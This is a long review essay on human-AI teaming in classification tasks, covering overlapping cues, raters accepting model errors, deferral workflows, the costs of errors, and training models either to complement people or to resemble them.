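A picture of a cat might have an outline, colour and background that each favour "dog" by 1, and ears whose shape favours "cat" by 4. A person who uses all four cues leans towards "cat" by 1, which is right. The model uses the three misleading cues, plus another that favours "dog" by 0.5, but not the ears, so its total is 3.5 towards "dog". If the person fully trusts the model and adds its total to their own, they get 2.5 towards "dog" and give up the right answer. Counting the three shared cues only once would give 0.5 towards "cat".

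Kong and colleagues define overlap as the share of the model's cues that the person already has, which is three out of four here. For a person who ignores overlap completely, they derive exact limits on when the team does best. The table applies their formulas to a person who is 80% accurate and fully trusts the model.

| Overlap | Person does better alone if the model's accuracy is | Team does best if it is | Model does better alone if it is |
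|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | never | below 90.2% | above 90.2% |
| 50% | never | below 85.8% | above 85.8% |
| 70% | below 70.3% | 70.3% to 82.9% | above 82.9% |
| 90% | below 77.4% | 77.4% to 80.8% | above 80.8% |

Even a weak model helps when overlap is small, but at 90% overlap the team beats both members only if the model is almost exactly as good as the person. A weak model does harm once overlap exceeds 1 − trust/2, so a person who gives the model half weight is not harmed until overlap exceeds 75%. Distrust therefore partly makes up for double counting, and encouraging staff to trust a model more could lower their accuracy if the model mostly repeats what they already know.

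The evidence for this mechanism is much weaker than the mathematics. Kong and colleagues tested their model on ChatBench, a set of recordings of online workers answering multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with an AI's answer. The workers' accuracy rose from 61% alone to 82% with the AI. They gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and at that level of trust the AI's help could do harm only if the overlap exceeded 86%. The estimated overlap was 7% with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 13% with Meta's smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The data showed that workers did not ignore overlap completely, but not how much of it they took into account.

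The larger problem with GPT-4o was that workers trusted it too little. The model was 88.4% accurate alone, and workers reached 85.1% with its help. They followed it in about 70% of disagreements. A fitted rule that followed it in 92% would have raised their accuracy to 87.7%. A person and a classifier looking at the same photograph may share far more cues than a person and a chatbot answering an exam question, so double counting could matter more for images. Kong and colleagues suggest applying their method to radiologists reading X-rays, which would test this.

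### Help that lowers accuracy where the model is wrong

Average accuracy can hide how often people accept the model's mistakes, because its advice also corrects some of their own. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects with 416 raters and 3,957 written items. The tasks included checking facts, recognising deception and judging whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. Three raters judged each item, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. In one condition the raters worked alone. In another they saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, in random order and with a short reason for each.

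| | Items on which Sonnet was right (65.3%) | Items on which Sonnet was wrong (34.7%) | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 76.2% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| People with Sonnet's candidates | 83.5% | 20.6% | 61.7% |

The left-hand column is calculated from the published changes and totals. Total accuracy hardly changed, but people became much worse on the items the model got wrong, where the team needed them. Before assistance, the person, the model or both were right on 78% of items. With assistance, this fell to about 72%, which lowered the highest accuracy that any rule for choosing between their answers could reach. When Shi and colleagues applied a rule that picked the more confident side, accuracy on the items the model got wrong was still 7.2 points lower with assisted answers than with unassisted ones.

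Showing raters alternative answers did not prevent this. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters chose the right one in only 11% of cases on a test of deception and 16% on a test of emotional understanding. Raters also missed some errors that most people would have caught without help. Committees were right on 89.7% of detailed plans for unsafe actions when unassisted, but on 81.2% when they saw Sonnet's candidates.

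A second kind of help, in which Google's Gemini split each task into steps and filled in most of the answers, showed the same pattern but with better overall accuracy. It rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

The total with Sonnet was unchanged partly because it combines very different tasks. Candidates lowered accuracy by 26 points on one set of 300 factual questions, and without that set the total would have risen by about a point. On those questions the benchmark version of the model could search the web but the assisting version could not, so raters sometimes saw advice that was worse than the benchmark answer. Shi and colleagues also warn that the comparisons are observational and don't establish what the assistance caused. None of the items were images, so the result applies to image classification only by analogy, although the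 fall in sensitivity on unmarked cancers is consistent with it.

### Images that nobody reads

Under deferral, a model's mistake can go unnoticed because no person reviews the case. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* examined a system in which ophthalmologists read only the eye images that the AI flags, so any disease the AI fails to flag stays undetected. Sensitivity fell significantly for diabetic retinopathy and age-related macular degeneration, and stayed the same for retinal vein occlusion.

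Making the AI flag more images recovered part of the loss for diabetic retinopathy and required only a little extra reading. For macular degeneration it recovered little, despite a much larger increase in reading, which means that many of the missed cases must have had scores far below the threshold. Several of them looked atypical, for example because of extensive scarring. Having specialists review borderline negatives, as the study proposes, would miss unusual eyes that the model confidently misclassifies, because their scores aren't borderline. Specialists would have to read a random sample of the unflagged images to estimate how many such cases there are.

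Leaving images unread by a person does more harm when the person and the model make different errors. If they fail on the same images, the person would not have caught the model's mistakes. If their errors are independent and the person is 90% accurate, the person would have been right on nine out of ten of the unread images that the model got wrong. The labour saved is the same in both cases.

### What the errors cost

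So far every error has counted equally. In the earlier example, the person and the model make independent errors and are each 90% accurate on 1,000 images, so the person alone makes 100 errors. Suppose the person rejects 70% of the model's wrong answers when their own answer is right, and accepts 90% of the model's right answers when their own is wrong. The last column counts an error three times if the person gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one.

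| Who would be right alone | Images | Errors that remain | Cost if giving way costs triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Only the person | 90 | 27 | 81 |
| Only the model | 90 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 190 | 46 | 100 |

The team makes fewer than half as many errors as the person alone, but at triple cost the whole benefit disappears. The break-even point is easy to calculate for any team:

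break-even cost = mistakes corrected / right answers lost

Here the model corrects 81 of the person's mistakes and turns 27 of their right answers into wrong ones, so the break-even cost is 81/27 = 3. If the person rejected only half of the model's wrong answers, the break-even cost would be 1.8.

The rates in this example favor the team. Among the endoscopists, the tool's output corrected about 830 mistakes when only the tool was right and turned 540 right answers into wrong ones, so they would break even if a mistake made by giving way to the tool were about 1.5 times as bad as an ordinary one. If it were even 60% worse, these endoscopists would have done better without the tool. Accepting fewer of the model's corrections matters as much as accepting more of its errors. If the person in the example accepted 40% of the corrections (close to the rate in the laboratory experiments with faces,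 crimes and dates) instead of 90%, 91 errors would remain and the break-even ratio would fall to 1.3.

### The case for and against tolerating unlike errors

A team may be able to choose between two equally accurate models, one that makes the same kinds of mistakes as the staff and one that fails mostly on images the staff find easy. The first argument for the second model is that it shares fewer mistakes with the staff, which raises the team's best-case accuracy. The team can check this on its own labelled images by counting how often both the staff and the model are right, only the staff are right, only the model is right, and both are wrong.

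The argument also needs people to recognise model errors that are unlike their own. This premise has the most direct support, which comes from the experiment with equally accurate aids and, less directly, from the false marks on calcifications and masses. But screening readers missed many cancers with an aid that they had found without one, and committees accepted unsafe plans that they nearly always judged correctly by themselves. None of the medical experiments varied how human-like the mistakes were while holding the model's accuracy fixed, which is the comparison needed to choose between the two models.

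People would also have to keep looking for errors after months in which the model is nearly always right. No experiment described here lasted long enough to test this. The reader studies used short sessions, and the model was wrong in roughly a third to a half of the cases, far more often than any product a hospital would buy. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a paper on why people overlook rare targets, cites research in which inaccurate computer marks led people to miss more cancers. The radiologists in the aneurysm study said that having an AI result encourages complacency. If vigilance fades with time, the short experiments overstate how often people catch model errors that differ from their own.

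Critics of pairing people with a model that makes different errors have solid evidence that people, including specialists, give up right answers for wrong ones. Their objection holds only if the team loses more this way than it gains from the model's corrections, and nobody appears to have measured that loss for image classification.

Unlike errors, which a competent person would not have made, may be worse than errors that people and the model share. After an unlike error, a patient could fairly say that the tool caused the harm, and a hospital might find the mistake hard to defend. But a shared error can be just as serious for the patient, whose cancer goes undetected in both cases. The claim that unlike errors are worse therefore depends partly on blame, and people will disagree about how much weight blame deserves.

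People took correct advice from aids whose errors were unlike human errors about as often as from aids with random errors, which is evidence against the further objection that unlike errors reduce trust.

Based on the premises supported by evidence, a model whose errors differ from people's is the better choice when someone answers every image before seeing the model's output and errors are about equally serious whoever caused them. The advantage is much less certain when staff see the output first, and it disappears on images that nobody reads, because only the model's own accuracy matters there. A hospital could use its own judgement in place of the missing figure for how much worse a mistake caused by the tool is than a reader's own. It could record its readers' answers before and after they see the model's output on a few hundred labelled scans, calculate how much worse a tool-caused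 mistake would have to be to cancel the advantage, and ask whether its clinicians consider it worse than that.

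## Training models to complement people or to resemble them

A hospital choosing between finished models has to accept the mistakes each one makes, but developers can influence those mistakes during training. Byun and Wilder suggested this approach after prompting for different errors proved unreliable. Some researchers train a model to be right where people are wrong. Others train it to judge images as people do, which may have the opposite effect on a team.

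### Counting only the errors that reach the team

Ordinary training penalises a model for every image it gets wrong. Under deferral, some of those penalties are pointless, because a model's mistake on an image that goes to the person never becomes the team's answer. Learning to defer is a family of methods that train a model together with its deferral rule, called a router. The training objective counts only the errors of whichever one answers:

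team error = average over all images of [ (1 − r) × (1 if the model is wrong) + r × (1 if the person is wrong) ]

Here r is 1 if the router sends the image to the person and 0 if it leaves it to the model. Developers need training images with a known true label and a recorded human answer.

Suppose a test has 50 pictures of everyday objects and 50 of dog breeds. A person labels 48 of the objects and 30 of the breeds correctly. The model is too small to learn both groups well, so it can improve on one only by getting worse on the other. A router sends the objects to the person and the breeds to the model.

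| | Objects right (of 50) | Breeds right (of 50) | Accuracy alone | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 48 | 30 | 78% | – |
| Model with ordinary training | 43 | 37 | 80% | 85% |
| Model trained for the team | 30 | 45 | 75% | 93% |

The model trained for the team is worse on objects because its mistakes there don't hurt the team's accuracy, and better on breeds because it uses its limited capacity on them. It is less accurate alone but a better partner, though this depends on the router. If the router split each group at random, half to the person and half to the model, the team would score 79% with the ordinary model and 76.5% with the model trained for the team.

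Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, make a similar argument and also show how to train such a system. Training adjusts a network in small steps, but a count of errors gives it little to follow, because the count changes only when an answer flips. They therefore treat "defer" as one more label and minimise a smoother quantity:

loss = −log p(true label) − (1 if the person is right) × log p(defer)

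The network's probabilities for all labels, including "defer", add up to 1. Suppose "cat" is correct for 70% of images like this one and the person is right on 80% of them. The loss is lowest when the network gives "cat" 0.7/1.8, or 0.39, and "defer" 0.8/1.8, or 0.44, so it sends the image to the person. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising this loss produces the best router and classifier if nothing limits what the network can learn.

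The same proof shows that team training changes a model's errors for the better only when the model can't fit everything, because it is small or has too few examples. Otherwise, the best classifier for the team is also the best classifier alone, and the team needs only a good router.

### Galaxies and lymph nodes

Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, tested this kind of training on two image tasks, using recorded human answers. In the first, Galaxy Zoo volunteers sorted galaxies into five classes. One volunteer's label was treated as the human answer, and the consensus of more than 30 volunteers was treated as the correct answer. In the second, pathologists checked 127 tissue slides for breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. Their diagnoses under realistic time pressure were the human answers, and an expert with unlimited time supplied the correct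 ones.

Wilder and colleagues compared two procedures. The fixed procedure trains a model for its own accuracy and then builds a router around it, while the joint procedure trains both together. They measured total loss, which is the team's errors plus a penalty for each question put to the person. In the version that estimates the value of a human answer, joint training cut the loss on galaxies by 39% on average for a one-layer network and by about 9% for two-layer networks. On lymph nodes, the average cuts were 4.5% for one layer and under 2% for two. Consistent with the theory, the smallest networks gained most. Joint training also helped more when a missed cancer was penalized twice as heavily as a false alarm.

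One galaxy class made up over 70% of the images and was easy for the model. As expected, the jointly trained system sent those images to people less often, and sent images from the classes that were hard for the model more often. On another class, the jointly trained model made more errors than the fixed one when used alone, but fewer when it could draw on people's answers.

Among the lymph node slides, more than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing only 10% of the slides. The fixed model was wrong on 29% of that group and the jointly trained model on none. In exchange, the jointly trained model made more errors in a group where the pathologists were almost perfect. This is the clearest example of the intended effect, but it rests on very few cases. The first group had about 13 of the 127 slides, so the improvement there was about four slides, and the overall loss fell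 by only 2%.

### The most accurate model and the best teammate

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, asked the same question about a person who receives advice. The person sees the model's answer and its confidence, then either accepts the answer or solves the task alone. In their main experiments, a right final answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, with half a point deducted for the effort of solving the task. The person was always right when solving it.

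Accepting a model's answer with confidence p earns 2p − 1 points on average, and solving the task earns 0.5, so the person should accept when the model's confidence is 0.75 or more. Improving the model's accuracy on images where its confidence stays below 0.75 doesn't help the team, because the person solves those anyway. A model that is confidently right more often can therefore lead to a higher team score even if it makes more mistakes overall.

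The argument is sound, but the experiments on real data did not support it. Bansal and colleagues trained two types of model on six datasets, two of them artificial and the others about credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital. The expected score, which assumes the model's confidence is accurate, rose in ten of the twelve comparisons. The score calculated from actual right and wrong answers fell in nine, including all eight on real data.

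On the reoffending data and one of the two credit datasets, both scores ended at 0.5, the score a team gets if the person solves every case. Training had apparently made these models so unsure that the person never accepted their advice. An exhaustive search of simple two-input classifiers found some that beat the most accurate model, but by at most 0.007 points on real data.

The setup also leaves out error diversity, because the person is equally accurate on every case. It shows how a model can reduce the amount of checking a person has to do, but it provides little evidence about whether the model's mistakes should differ from the person's.

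### People who see only the deferred images

Training on recorded answers assumes that a person's accuracy on an image doesn't depend on which other images the router sends them. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested this assumption with live participants.

They first showed that routers can send people a disproportionate share of some kinds of cases. In a set of chest X-rays, 3.21% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. Three learning-to-defer methods each passed about 10% of all test images to a person, but 38% to 48% of those showing a collapsed lung.

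226 people each classified 150 galaxies as smooth or non-smooth, without feedback. The researchers drew the images from those a learning-to-defer system had deferred, and controlled the proportion of smooth galaxies. People classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when half the galaxies were smooth, but 62% when nine in ten were. They were also less accurate on non-smooth galaxies when those were the majority. Overall accuracy averaged 75% with the balanced mix and about 65% with either uneven one.

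People may have expected a balanced mix and begun to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. In the uneven groups, the longer the run, the more likely people were to be wrong when they switched answers. Pesenti and colleagues treat this explanation as exploratory and suggest warning people that the mix may be uneven.

A loss of ten points could cancel the gain from a well-trained router. But the experiment did not compare a team-trained model with an ordinary one, so it does not show which makes the better team. Pesenti and colleagues also cite a more encouraging 2023 experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, in which people felt more capable when they worked on images a model had deferred than when they worked on images picked at random.

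### Training on human similarity judgments

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) instead tried to make models represent images more as people do. They used a task in which a person picks the odd one out of three pictures. The choices show which things people regard as alike.

Human choices are expensive to collect, so the researchers first adjusted a large image-text model to match an existing set. Its agreement with people rose from 44% to 62%. Guessing gives 33%, and the inconsistency of human choices limits agreement to about 67%. The researchers then used this teacher model to generate choices for 10 million sets of three ImageNet photographs and trained other networks to reproduce them.

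On new sets showing three very different things, the original networks picked the same odd one out as most people in 35% to 57% of cases, and the retrained networks did so in 66% to 69%. A single person agreed with the majority of the others in 62% of cases. Retraining also improved ordinary classification, raising accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons with one labelled example per category.

None of these measures is kappa, so the gains in similarity don't establish that error consistency rose. Two judges can agree on which pictures belong together and still mislabel different ones. The gains also don't establish whether a team would do better or worse.

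Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that models tend to get wrong and people handle better, which suggests how the errors may have shifted. When a model learns to label a picture that the person already gets right, both are right, so the team's worst-case accuracy rises while its best-case accuracy stays the same. This change makes the model safer for a team that settles disagreements badly, but adds no right answers that the person lacked.

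The retraining also made the networks more likely to be uncertain about the same sets as people. For sets of very different things, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times was at most 0.18 before the retraining and about 0.5 afterwards. If this carried over to labelling, a router that defers to people whenever the model is unsure would send them more of the images that they also find hard.

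### Sharing concepts without sharing mistakes

A faithful model of human vision should fail on the images that people fail on, which are the images where a good partner should be right. The results of Steyvers and colleagues imply this conflict, since the gain from pooling two equally accurate judges shrinks as the latent correlation between them rises.

Amin and colleagues compared training models to complement people with training them to resemble people, using photographs of five everyday objects and five dog breeds. People tend to be accurate and confident about the objects but often confuse the breeds. They trained one model to give the same answers as people where people are confident, and another to be right where people are unsure. They calculated team accuracy by assuming that people trust advice less when it contradicts an answer they are confident in. People alone scored 65.1%.

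| How the researchers trained the model | Model alone | Simulated team |
|---|---|---|
| For its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| To match people where they are confident | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| To be right where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| For team accuracy under the assumed rule | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models, matching and complementary, with advice from the more confident one | 82.6% | 75.1% |

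The matching and complementary models were about equally accurate alone, but the team did nine points better with the complementary one. The complementary model's advantage over the ordinary model was under one point. Amin and colleagues favour combining the two specialists, which gave the best team. But that team was 7.5 points less accurate than the advice it received, so always following the advice would have been better. The researchers had stopped training each model early, at about human accuracy, so that people could still contribute.

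The matching model is also likely to repeat a person's confident mistakes, because it is trained to match the person's answer rather than the correct one. This does no harm in the simulation, where people never change a confident answer. Real people sometimes do, and a model that repeated their mistake would deprive them of a chance to correct it.

Matching people's answers is a stricter kind of resemblance than sharing their concepts. Concepts determine which categories seem similar, and so which wrong label a person or model is likely to choose. Whether a person or model errs on a particular picture also depends on how much detail they can make out and how many examples they have seen. A model could group dog breeds as people do and still recognise a breed that most people can't name.

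Tuli and colleagues found that similarity in wrong labels did not track kappa across models, which suggests that the two can vary separately. In experiments by Muttenthaler and colleagues, one network was retrained to learn human concepts, and its accuracy on pet photographs with one labelled example per category rose 2.7-fold. That task requires fine distinctions between similar animals, which people found hard in the dog-breed photographs, so learning human concepts evidently did not stop the network from improving there.

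Other evidence suggests that the retraining could lead models and people to share more errors. Before the retraining, one network represented lizards much like some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. A person would easily catch a mistake caused by this confusion. If the retraining mainly removes such mistakes, a larger share of the remaining ones will be on unclear pictures that people also get wrong. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that human judgment is flawed and that perfect alignment with it may not always be desirable.

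Researchers could settle the question for a given network by having its original and retrained versions label photographs that people have already labeled, such as the noisy ones from the pooling experiments. If the retrained version is right on at least as many of the photographs people got wrong as the original is, its human-like concepts have not reduced the team's best-case accuracy.
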